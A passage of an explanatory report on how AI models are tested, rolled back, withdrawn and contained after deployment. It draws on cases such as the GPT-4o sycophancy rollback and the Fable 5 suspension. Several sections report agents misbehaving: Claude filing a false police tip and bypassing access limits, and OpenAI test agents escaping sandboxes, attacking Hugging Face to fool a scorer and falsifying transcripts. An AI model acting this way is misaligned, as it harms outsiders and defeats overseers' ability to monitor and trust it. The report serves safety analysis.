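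The full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports more mixed results. For kinds of misbehavior whose frequency changed a lot, the method predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, against 7 of 13 for OpenAI's older tests. But across all 20 kinds, it did no better than assuming that nothing would change. Its worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for a trick in which the model used a web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most errors of this size to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers can probably reduce.

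Like a small release stage, simulation can miss rare failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a run of one million. Simulation also cannot show how a person changes over weeks of use, because the new model writes only one answer per conversation.

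Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, propose a way to learn more about rare failures from each test. A model that refuses a dangerous request may comply if someone asks 10,000 times. The researchers therefore estimate the probability that each request produces a harmful answer, rather than recording one answer per request. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), a version of the earlier formula in which the risk varies. Most of the danger usually comes from a few requests with high probabilities. The researchers plot the ten highest on a transformed scale, fit a line to them, and extend it to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set of requests.

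Researchers used this method to predict the worst case among 90,000 requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances from a sample of 900. Of these forecasts, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is precise enough to warn a company that a problem is coming, but not to predict exactly when. However, another AI model wrote the requests, and the method assumes that attackers do not learn from their failures, although real attackers do.

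Detecting slow harms requires following people for longer. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month, and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have made people worse off, or people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more. A company could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning users to the old or new version and comparing the groups over several months. It would have to keep the old model running for longer, and stop the comparison early if one group did clearly worse.

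Outside researchers can do little of this, because the conversations are private and companies hold most of them. OpenAI tested whether a public collection called WildChat could replace private conversations in its simulations. With 100,000 WildChat conversations, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough for outsiders to roughly check a company's claims about common misbehavior. To check claims about slow harms, they would also need to know what happened to users after the conversations ended.

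## Can a hosted model and its effects be taken back?

Some faults will get past even a careful staged release, and the company then has to correct a model already in general use. A company that hosts the model can change the instructions or filters around it, restore an older version, or remove access. These measures differ in how fast they work and how much they disrupt, but none reverses what people or agents did while the faulty model was running.

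### Undoing the GPT-4o update

When OpenAI corrected GPT-4o in April 2025, it changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The full rollback took around 24 hours because, OpenAI says, it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. People were using the model while engineers replaced it, and a hurried switch could have caused an outage.

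The prompt change was faster because it left the weights alone, but that also meant it could only counteract the flattery. The rollback removed the faulty weights, along with everything else in the update. OpenAI believed that several changes had caused the fault together, so it could not just remove one and keep the rest. A company that relies on rollback also needs an older version that is better, and the version OpenAI restored had been too flattering as well.

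The faulty version was live for four days, and the rollback took only about one of them. If the company had recognized the fault on Friday, when users began to complain, it would have saved at least two days. Faster rollback tools are therefore of limited use to a company that is slow to recognize a fault.

The rollback also did not affect conversations that had already taken place. OpenAI admits that the faulty version validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. If someone quit a job that weekend because ChatGPT praised the idea, the rollback on Tuesday did not undo that decision. Some of the effect may also have persisted in ChatGPT's memory, since details it saved about a user during those four days could still have influenced the restored model's answers. OpenAI has seen cases in which memory made flattery worse, though it has no evidence that memory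 does so broadly.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Removing access is the most drastic measure, and in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take it. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, and it received an export control directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive immediately barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it removed everyone's access to both models. Its other models stayed available.

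The government has given only a brief explanation. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the administration cited national security and feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, later wrote that officials had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable 5 had "alignment" with US interests.

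Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said the letter gave no details of the concern and officials had described their evidence only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, the jailbreak essentially meant asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The flaws the model found were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if governments recalled models over findings like this, no leading developer could release a new one. It still thought the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

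In a fuller account on June 30, Anthropic disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Other models could produce the same demonstration, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, which nobody could have taken back.

Anthropic's view that the bypass was minor has some support. By the company's account, researchers at the department that sent the order thought highly of the safeguards. But on June 12 officials did not have the results of two weeks of testing. If the bypass had unlocked everything Mythos 5 can do, they would have been right to cut access first and investigate afterwards.

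Access returned in stages. On June 26 the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations, which Bove describes as more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1, 19 days after the suspension. Other Mythos 5 partners, including those abroad, were still waiting for access.

Fable 5 returned with the new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests. When this happens to a programmer, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, so Fable 5 is still unavailable for some harmless work.

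The episode shows how quickly a provider can switch off a hosted model. Anthropic announced the shutdown on the day the letter arrived, and about 24 hours after the letter, Bloomberg Government reported that access was off for all customers. Anthropic had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, none of whom had to install or delete anything. The legal order also contributed to the speed. Bove cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to pull Fable 5 voluntarily and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted.

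But Anthropic had to end all use by every customer, even though the order concerned foreign nationals and the bypass concerned one kind of request. O'Brien and colleagues had described narrower measures, such as blocking certain people or certain abilities, but a company can use these only if it has the right information about its users and their requests. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. Such checks would allow a narrower suspension next time, though people would have to prove their citizenship to use a chatbot.

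The broad cutoff also hurt safety, because the partners who lost Mythos 5 had received it to find and fix flaws in important software. Even the first of them to get it back went without it for two weeks.

The suspension is much less informative about dependence, because the models had been available for only three days. A customer who had switched to Fable 5 on Tuesday could switch back to Opus 4.8 on Friday and would still have their old instructions and habits. For most people this withdrawal was close to a rollback. Switching back would have been harder a year later, after customers had rebuilt their products around Fable 5 and Anthropic had perhaps retired their previous models.

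### When people depend on a model

OpenAI first tried to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT after 15 months. On August 7, 2025, it released GPT-5 as the default model and took GPT-4o away from most users without warning. Users began complaining almost immediately. Within three days Sam Altman had promised to bring GPT-4o back, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, and OpenAI then restored it as an option for paying users. Altman conceded that it had been a mistake to suddenly withdraw a model that people depended on in their work.

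Work was only part of it. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analyzed 1,482 English posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between August 6 and 14. Two researchers read every post and labeled what its author seemed to have lost:

- About 13% of the posts showed practical dependence. One person had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice a huge blow. Others had spent a long time learning the model's quirks and building their routines around its answers.
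- About 27% showed emotional attachment, often to the model as a friend or companion.
- About 6% showed both, and these posts also count toward the two figures above.

These are shares of protest posts, so they don't measure how many ChatGPT users felt this way. Only 381 accounts wrote the posts, people may exaggerate their grief in public, and almost six in ten posts fit none of the study's categories. Lai also concludes that the loss of choice was a key catalyst that turned private complaints into a collective protest about users' rights. The statistics cannot establish this, as Lai acknowledges in the methods section, because they show only that the two kinds of language tended to appear together. The reaction extended beyond English-speaking X users. For *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) collected 150 posts in Japanese and English from several platforms.

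People who feel attached to a model may not accept a substitute, even a more capable one. Lai describes earlier research on Soulmate, a companion app that shut down. Some users tried to recreate their companion on another service, while others felt that it belonged to that one app and mourned it as dead. In Perrow's terms, the first group had found a substitute and so were more loosely coupled to the app. A business can test a second model in advance and keep it ready, but a backup companion is unlikely to help someone grieving for the first one.

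GPT-4o was also the model whose flattery had led to the rollback in April. The warmth that people missed in August was not necessarily the same trait, but the two are hard to separate, and both gave people a reason to come back. A fault that users enjoy is therefore harder to withdraw than one they want fixed, such as frequent crashing. When a company removes a version that encourages users' delusions, some of the loudest protests may come from the people that version harmed most.

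OpenAI removed GPT-4o more gradually the second time. On January 29, 2026, it announced that the model would leave ChatGPT on February 13, about six months after the first attempt. OpenAI (2026) explains that users had asked for more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. In the meantime, the company had improved its newer models' personality and let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic they were. By then, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day.

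The 0.1% of users who still chose GPT-4o could have been hundreds of thousands of people, since ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025. If OpenAI also counted free users, who could not choose GPT-4o, the share among those with a choice was higher.

Platformer recommends at least several months' notice before a company shuts off a model, except where there is a risk of catastrophic harm. That seems right for ordinary retirements, but safety withdrawals fall under the exception. A company facing a dangerous fault cannot spend six months making a new model's tone friendlier and waiting for users to switch. It has to reduce their dependence on the faulty model beforehand, for instance by keeping an older model running and encouraging customers to test their products on it.

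Neither case shows what would happen if a company had to withdraw a deeply embedded model because it was dangerous. OpenAI had no safety reason for removing GPT-4o in August, so it gave up little by reversing the decision. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February but left the API unchanged, so other companies' products built on GPT-4o kept working. O'Brien and colleagues expected companies to resist withdrawal more strongly as more products came to rely on a model. The August protest by chatbot users is consistent with that prediction, but it is a much weaker test than the failure of thousands of business products would be.

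### Actions that outlast the model

Agents can cause lasting effects without a person acting on their answers. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates what an agent has in its context from the changes it has made to the outside world. Engineers can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but the outside changes remain unless someone reverses them. Replacing the model affects only what the agent does next.

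A small incident in July 2026 illustrates this. Anthropic had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police ask for information about unsolved homicides. At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, Claude filled in the tip form. It wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description of the killer. Claude left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

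Anthropic had forbidden Claude to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But the instructions "did not rule out form submissions," according to the company's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone, but a detective reading the tip would have had no way of knowing that.

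The police learned of the false tip only when Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded, so nobody had read it in time to be misled. Nobody at Anthropic had planned the spam label, which was a lucky buffer of the kind that Perrow associated with loosely coupled systems.

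Anthropic discovered the submission on September 28, 72 days after it happened, and notified the police on October 7 or 8. The police called the delay "unacceptable." If the tip had reached an investigator, withdrawing Haiku 4.5 that same night would not have affected the investigation. A correction sent to the police would have helped, but Anthropic could not send one until it knew what its model had done.

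Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a restriction to reach data behind an access token or a fee. The company judges that these cases had minimal real-world effects. A server's owner can fix the flaw and cancel the token, but cannot undo the disclosure of data that Claude has already retrieved.

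Anthropic's response relied heavily on isolation. Bot Mutiny reports that the company cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. It moved some evaluations offline and stopped others. It was also changing Claude's training, but acknowledged that training alone is not yet enough. Perrow would have approved of putting isolation before training, because an agent without an internet connection cannot submit a form to the police, even if its instructions are incomplete.

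### Which actions can be undone

Agents usually need some connection to the outside world to do useful work, so engineers have tried to sort actions by how reversible they are. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes, each with a rule for how freely an agent may act.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Reading a database | Act freely |
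| Restorable | Putting back a saved earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then tell the user |
| Compensable | A further step with a known, limited cost | Creating a database table, which someone can later delete | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| Hard to recover | Another person's help, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing who has access to an account | Ask every time |
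| Irreversible | Recovery is impossible | Sending information to outsiders, or destroying the only copy of a file | Never act alone |

An action counts as restorable only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or whoever it acts for can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. A public post fails the last condition even if it is deleted, because its readers still know what it contained.

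By this standard, the false police tip was irreversible as soon as Claude submitted it. *Task-State Governance* (2026) uses a looser scheme, in which an agent can compensate for a mistaken notification by sending a cancellation. This would give the agent more freedom to send messages. A cancellation works if it arrives before anyone has acted on the original, which depends on the recipient as well as the agent. The stricter standard is safer for a message to the police about a murder, but it would be excessive for a meeting invitation sent to the wrong colleague.

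Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools that agents can reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. They labeled 333 of the tools as having no effect and 115 of the remaining 203, more than half, as irreversible.

These figures are draft ratings of tools and don't reflect how often agents use each one. The researchers drafted the ratings with an AI system's help. When one of them reviewed a sample, again with AI help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 of the other 73 put the tool in a more serious class. If the draft is wrong, it probably makes agents' actions look easier to undo than they are.

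Undoing an action can erase work that other people have done since, even when the original state can be restored. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and a colleague then made a separate change. Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work in all eight tests. A more careful method merged the two sets of changes. It removed only the agent's edit when the edits were in different paragraphs, but stopped and left the decision to a person when both had changed the same line.

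In a more worrying test, deleting a database table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone else had since added. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, so the recovery would have passed a simple check. Rolling back a model carries a similar risk, because customers may have adapted their own software to the new version.

Other researchers build the undoing into the agent. Most borrow from the "saga," a method database engineers devised in the 1980s for long, multi-step jobs, which pairs each step with one that undoes it. If an agent has booked a flight and then cannot find a hotel, it cancels the flight. *POLAR* (2026) describes two such systems. SagaLLM plans the undo steps while it sets up the job and runs them in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS keeps a running list of completed actions, and a separate undo agent works back through it when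 a severity score shows that a change should be undone. *POLAR* objects that people can examine these undo steps only after the agent has acted. Its own system works out the undo steps beforehand and refuses any action it cannot reverse well enough.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of some kind in 27 of 435 works, or about 6%, including systems that can only correct an agent's stored memory. Even fewer can undo an outside effect, such as a payment or a deletion. The survey attributes part of the problem to poor records. If an agent acts on a false entry in its memory, engineers can repair the consequences only if the system recorded which actions followed from that entry.

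Since undoing is so unreliable, an alternative is to make the agent ask for approval before acting. Waghmare and Sufi went through 2,158 recorded agent runs and marked where their software would have stopped for approval. It would have stopped before the harmful action in all 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action. A simpler rule, which mainly requires approval before an agent changes something, would have caught 18. Catching the other 11 depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak of information.

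But the software would also have stopped 1,904 times to ask for approval in 1,209 harmless runs. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent had originally done its job, only 119 would have finished without interrupting anyone. A person who has to approve that many ordinary steps may soon approve everything, as Maas warned about the operators of the Patriot missile system. These figures are estimates from old recordings, in which nobody had to approve or refuse anything.

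A delay can help where approval is too tiresome and reversal is impossible. Waghmare and Sufi's proposed classes allow for actions with an undo window, a period in which someone can still cancel them, as when an email program waits 30 seconds before sending. A company running an agent could likewise hold the agent's outgoing messages and forms for an hour, which would add the slack that tightly coupled systems lack. The hour would have given Anthropic a chance to stop the police tip, but only if a person or another program had checked the waiting forms that night.

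## Can failures be contained when many systems share a model?

Many of the things agents do can't be undone, so engineers also try to limit how far a failure spreads before anyone responds. Software companies have done this for decades, and four of their methods carry over to AI: separate compartments, automatic cut-offs, narrow permissions and fallbacks. Most of these methods rely on different parts failing at different times and for different reasons, which is doubtful when thousands of products run on the same few models.

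### Four methods from software

Ships have watertight walls so that a hole floods only one section of the hull. Software engineers do the same by giving each group of customers its own servers, so that a crash or a surge of requests in one group leaves the others working. An AI company can divide up copies of a model in the same way. It can also run each agent in a sandbox, a virtual computer sealed off from other machines. These compartments work well against crashes and overload, but not against a fault in the weights, which every copy shares.

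An automatic cut-off, which engineers call a circuit breaker, counts recent errors. If half of the last 20 requests to a service have failed, for example, the breaker stops sending requests and immediately returns an error or a simpler answer. This gives the service time to recover. After a minute the breaker lets one request through, and it resumes normal traffic if that one succeeds. But an ordinary breaker reacts to error codes and long delays, and a fluent wrong answer produces neither. AI companies therefore need breakers that react to a model's behavior. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to break out of a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person.

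Narrow permissions limit the damage from a fault even if nobody notices it. An agent that summarizes email needs to read messages but not send them, so without permission to send, it might write a bad summary but can't email it to anyone. This works even if every agent running on a model fails in the same hour. However, permissions usually limit each agent separately, so a thousand agents that may each spend $50 can together spend $50,000. The software that enforces a limit can also have gaps. In some of the cases that Anthropic reported in October 2026, Claude got around restrictions in the tool it used to fetch web pages.

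These three methods can all leave a customer without a working service. A fallback can keep the service running by passing the work to a second model, but its value depends on how often the second model fails when the first does.

### The arithmetic of a second model

Suppose that each of two models fails on a share p of requests. If their failures are unrelated, both fail with probability p². If the failures tend to coincide, the probability is

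p² + r·p(1 − p)

where r is the correlation between the failures. It is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when the models always fail together. At r = 1 the formula reduces to p, so the second model adds nothing. The table shows the results for two models that each fail on 5% of requests.

| Correlation (r) | Both models fail | Chance that the backup fails once the first model has failed |
|---|---|---|
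| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 33.5% |
| 0.6 | 3.1% | 62% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

If two models each fail on 5% of cases and one backs up the other, the system fails only when both do. When their failures are independent, the backup cuts the failure rate to a twentieth. A correlation of 0.1 between their failures nearly triples the rate at which both fail, and at a correlation of 0.6 the backup prevents only about two fifths of failures.

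The formula also assumes that the system detects every failure of the first model, because it calls the backup only when it detects one. If it detects only half, 2.5% of requests fail and never reach the backup. Even if the backup's failures are unrelated to the first model's, about 2.6% of requests then get a bad result, roughly ten times the figure in the table.

For the same pair of models, r can differ by type of failure. Two companies' servers may crash on unrelated days while their models give wrong answers to the same misleading question. A backup can therefore protect a customer well against outages but give little protection against wrong answers.

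### How alike the models' mistakes are

Research on shared failures has concentrated on wrong answers. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models picked the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one public set of test results, the models agreed 60% of the time. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, even when their developers differed.

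Another strong model, perhaps from the company's current supplier, is the obvious choice of backup but also the most likely to repeat the first model's mistakes. A weaker model from another supplier would make more mistakes, but they would overlap less with the first model's.

The 60% figure measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, whereas r depends on how often they fail together, so the figure can't be used as a value for r. Some of the agreement would also arise by chance, since two models guessing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Some wrong options are also closer to the truth than others, so two accurate models could choose the same one for separate reasons. Kim and colleagues point out that a 2025 measure by Goel and colleagues also uses agreement on correct answers and the models' stated probabilities. Kim and colleagues tried two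 other measures and found similar results. There is therefore good evidence that models err alike, but the row for 0.6 in the table remains an illustration.

Shared errors also weaken the cut-offs. Many companies use one model to check another's answers, and Kim and colleagues warn that correlated errors affect this practice. A checker that shares the first model's blind spots will miss the failures that should trigger the fallback.

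Researchers call reliance on a shared algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", after the farming practice of planting a single crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan studied firms that hire from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use a shared algorithm. The algorithm may be more accurate than any single firm's ranking, which gives each firm a good reason to adopt it. Yet even without a sudden shock or breakdown, the firms can end up with worse hires overall than if each had used its own less accurate judgment. When everyone uses one list, the firm that picks second takes the next name and repeats any errors in the list, whereas a separate ranking would have added new information.

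Bommasani and colleagues looked for such effects in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) by comparing how often every system in their data failed the same person with how often that would happen if the systems' failures were unrelated. In the table above, the ratio of the first rate to the second is about 12 at a correlation of 0.6. Sharing training data made outcomes more alike. Sharing a foundation model, a general model that companies adapt to many tasks, gave mixed results that depended on how the researchers adapted it. Two products built on the same model can therefore fail somewhat differently, though a customer can't assume they will.

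Not everyone accepts that monoculture is bad. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) rejects the quick analogy with farming and casts doubt on the claim that a shared algorithm makes the same people more likely to be shut out everywhere. It finds that arguments about people's control over their own prospects favor shared algorithms in some respects and varied ones in others. There is also evidence that variety need not reduce accuracy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts earlier research showing that many tasks have numerous equally accurate models that give different answers in individual cases. A bank choosing among small loan-scoring models may therefore be able to add variety without losing accuracy. This seems less likely for a company choosing among the strongest language models, where Kim and colleagues found that accuracy and shared errors rose together.

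Much of this debate concerns fairness in hiring and lending, but for containment, the number of systems that fail on the worst day matters more. Suppose that 100 hospitals each lose their AI system on one day in 100. If the failures are unrelated, about one hospital is affected on a typical day, and it can send patients or paperwork to another. If all 100 depend on one model that fails for everyone, the average is the same, but they all lose their systems on the same day and none can take work from another.

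### Cloudflare's outage of November 18, 2025

An AI component has already caused this kind of failure, although the model itself worked properly. Cloudflare's machines sit between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and blocking attacks. One of its products uses a machine learning model to estimate whether each visitor is a person or a bot, based on traits listed in a file. Cloudflare regenerates this file every few minutes and sends it to its whole network, because bot operators keep changing their tactics.

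Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The query that produced the file did not specify a database and had previously returned results from only one. After the change it also returned duplicates from a second, and the file more than doubled in length. The software that read the file had room for 200 traits, far more than the usual 60 or so. It crashed when the list exceeded 200, and visitors to sites across the network saw error pages.

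Finding the cause took most of three hours, partly because engineers were updating the database gradually. Each new file was distributed without a gradual rollout, and it could be good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it. The network therefore failed, recovered and failed again, which looked like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' machines, happened to go down at the same time. At 14:24 engineers stopped distributing new files, and by 14:30 they had sent out an older one. The last services recovered at 17:06.

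The failure also spread between products. Cloudflare's login check stopped working, so many customers could not reach the control panel when they needed to change their settings. Later, a backlog of login attempts and automatic retries overloaded the panel again, which is the problem that circuit breakers are meant to prevent. Some customers were still on an older version of the core software, but this did not contain the failure because the same file broke both versions. The older version did not crash, but it gave every visitor a score of zero, so sites that used the scores to block bots also blocked real people.

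On December 5 another change to Cloudflare's settings, made in a hurry to protect customers from a newly discovered flaw, cut off 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) admits that both changes had skipped the checks that new software must pass, as CrowdStrike's detection rules had in 2024. The company decided to make three main changes:

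- Changes to settings would go out in steps, and software would reverse them automatically if a step failed.
- Engineers would review the connections between important services on the assumption that either side may fail. For example, the program that reads the list of traits should have used a tested default when the new list was unusable.
- Staff would get faster emergency access to their tools, remove dependencies that run in a circle, and practice for emergencies more often.

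Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced on May 1 that the work was complete, but the next bad change will show whether it was effective.

An AI company could adopt most of this plan, but it would have to choose carefully what happens when a component fails. If a bot detector fails, Cloudflare can let everyone through, and the worst result is some unwanted traffic. If the classifier that keeps a model from helping with cyberattacks fails, letting everything through would give attackers that help. Blocking everything is safer, but then a fault in one small classifier can stop the whole product.

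### The isolated agents of July 2026

Cloudflare had too few barriers within its network, while OpenAI had separated its agents but left them with a shared service. In July 2026 the company was testing its models' hacking skills with tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox with no access to the internet or to other agents. But they all installed software through an internal service that could reach the internet. The agents used this service to post messages to one another and later to get out of their sandboxes.

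OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the reading, so the details are less certain than the overall course of events.

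Many of the agents had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The stuck agents looked for a way to fool the automated scorer, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They gained nothing because the scorer did not run the check they were trying to get around.

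The episode combined a shared model with a shared service. Most of the activity came from one unreleased research model, so many copies of the same weights were stuck on similar tasks and had the same reason to seek a way out. Once they could communicate, each discovery became available to all of them, and METR found that they reached goals no agent could have reached alone. Bad judgment also spread. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it considered this unauthorized, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO." A few agents refused to take part, which shows that copies of the same model did not always behave alike, but their refusals did not stop the others.

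OpenAI had a chance to disconnect the sandboxes earlier. A team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage of the shared service in early July did not know how significant this was. Staff rebuilt the service, which erased the message board, and closed a known security hole. This removed one route through the service, but the service still connected the sandboxes. The tests then resumed, and by July 8 the agents had a new board.

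OpenAI had also left off protections that it uses elsewhere. When it later ran the model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, its tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident. Monitoring also depends on accurate records, and METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined.

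OpenAI has since built more isolated sandboxes and added network controls so that one compromised component should not open a path to the internet. When staff receive one of the most severe alerts, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule works like a circuit breaker operated by a person. The measures also delayed training. OpenAI paused some training of its newest models, and in late August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behavior, was still on hold.

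### Anthropic disconnects its tests

Isolation failed in four of Anthropic's hacking tests, all built by the same outside partner. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems in all four. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic missed one of the cases when it first searched its records. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also reassigned teams, which had to meet security requirements before returning to their usual work.

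Anthropic went further in October when it took its internal evaluations off the live internet, a clear case of decoupling. If the disconnection is complete, it protects outsiders when a test goes wrong, whatever the cause. The summer's misconfigured tests show that a company has to check that it is complete and can't rely on the instructions given to the model.

Cutting off live web access makes testing less realistic. A saved copy of a website can't reproduce every fee, form and access rule that Claude meets on the real web, and several of the October cases involved these. Customers' agents still use the live web, so Anthropic now has fewer chances to see in tests what those agents may do. The cut-off also covers only evaluations, but Southern (2026) notes in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that some of the unintended actions occurred during the company's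 internal use of Claude. Once Anthropic restores access, the safety of outsiders will again depend on a person or program noticing the problem in time.

### Do fallbacks create new shared failures?

A fallback needs a router, the program that decides which model gets each request. Like Perrow's other safety devices, the router can fail. If it fails with probability q, independently of the models, the system fails with probability q + (1 − q)·B, where B is the probability that both models fail. In the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.6, the fallback is worth having only if the router fails on less than about 2% of requests. If the models' failures are uncorrelated, the limit is about 4.8%. A simple router should easily stay below either limit.

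The greater danger comes from many companies using the same router. Each may have fewer failures on average, but a fault in the router affects them all at once. Cloudflare's customers had put its network in front of their websites partly for protection, and its bot detector then cut off sites whose own servers were working. A business with two AI suppliers that both relied on Cloudflare could have lost access to both that morning.

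If most of a provider's customers choose the same rival as their backup, an outage at the provider sends all their traffic to the rival within minutes, and the extra load may make the rival fail too. A fallback to another model from the same company, such as from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, helps when a request is blocked or a model is withdrawn, but not when the company's servers break down.

People can also improvise substitutes, which Perrow counted as an advantage of loose coupling. But improvisation can create connections that nobody has examined. For example, when a company's chatbot stops working, an employee might leak confidential files by pasting them into a personal chatbot account. After the Cloudflare outage, the security news site Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for affected organizations, including whether staff had moved work to personal devices or unapproved services,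 whether anyone planned to reverse these changes, and what the deliberate fallback would be next time.

Customers could use the times of past outages to calculate how independent their backups are. If two providers are each down 1% of the time and their outages are unrelated, both will be down together for less than an hour a year. At a correlation of 0.6, they will be down together for about 53 hours. For wrong answers, researchers would need to run pairs of models on the same real tasks and publish how often both fail, as well as how often their wrong answers match.

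Companies could test the routers by switching off their main model for an hour without warning and recording whether the second model handled the load. They could also count how many hours of downtime a router prevented and how many it caused. But a few years without a major outage would be weak evidence that a router shared by thousands of companies is safe. Cloudflare's last outage on a similar scale had been in 2019, so a customer who reviewed five years of records in October 2025 would have found nothing comparable to the outage that followed.

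## What control remains after model weights are released?

Customers need open-weight models if they want to run them on their own machines instead of depending on a provider's servers or on a router shared by thousands of companies. But a developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of the tools it would use to correct a hosted model.

### What survives publication

According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, a developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor all use of the model, strengthen its safeguards as people find weaknesses, decide who has access, or withdraw it. O'Brien and colleagues consider their proposed corrections "largely unenforceable" for open models.

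| Measure | After the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Staged release | Possible only beforehand, because the developer can't narrow access again |
| Gradual rollout | The developer can update its own hosted copy in steps, but others update when they like or never |
| Rollback | Users can return to any version they have kept, but the developer can't make them |
| Withdrawal | Ends access only through the developer's servers and any other hosts that cooperate |
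| Patch | The developer can offer one but can't force anyone to install it |
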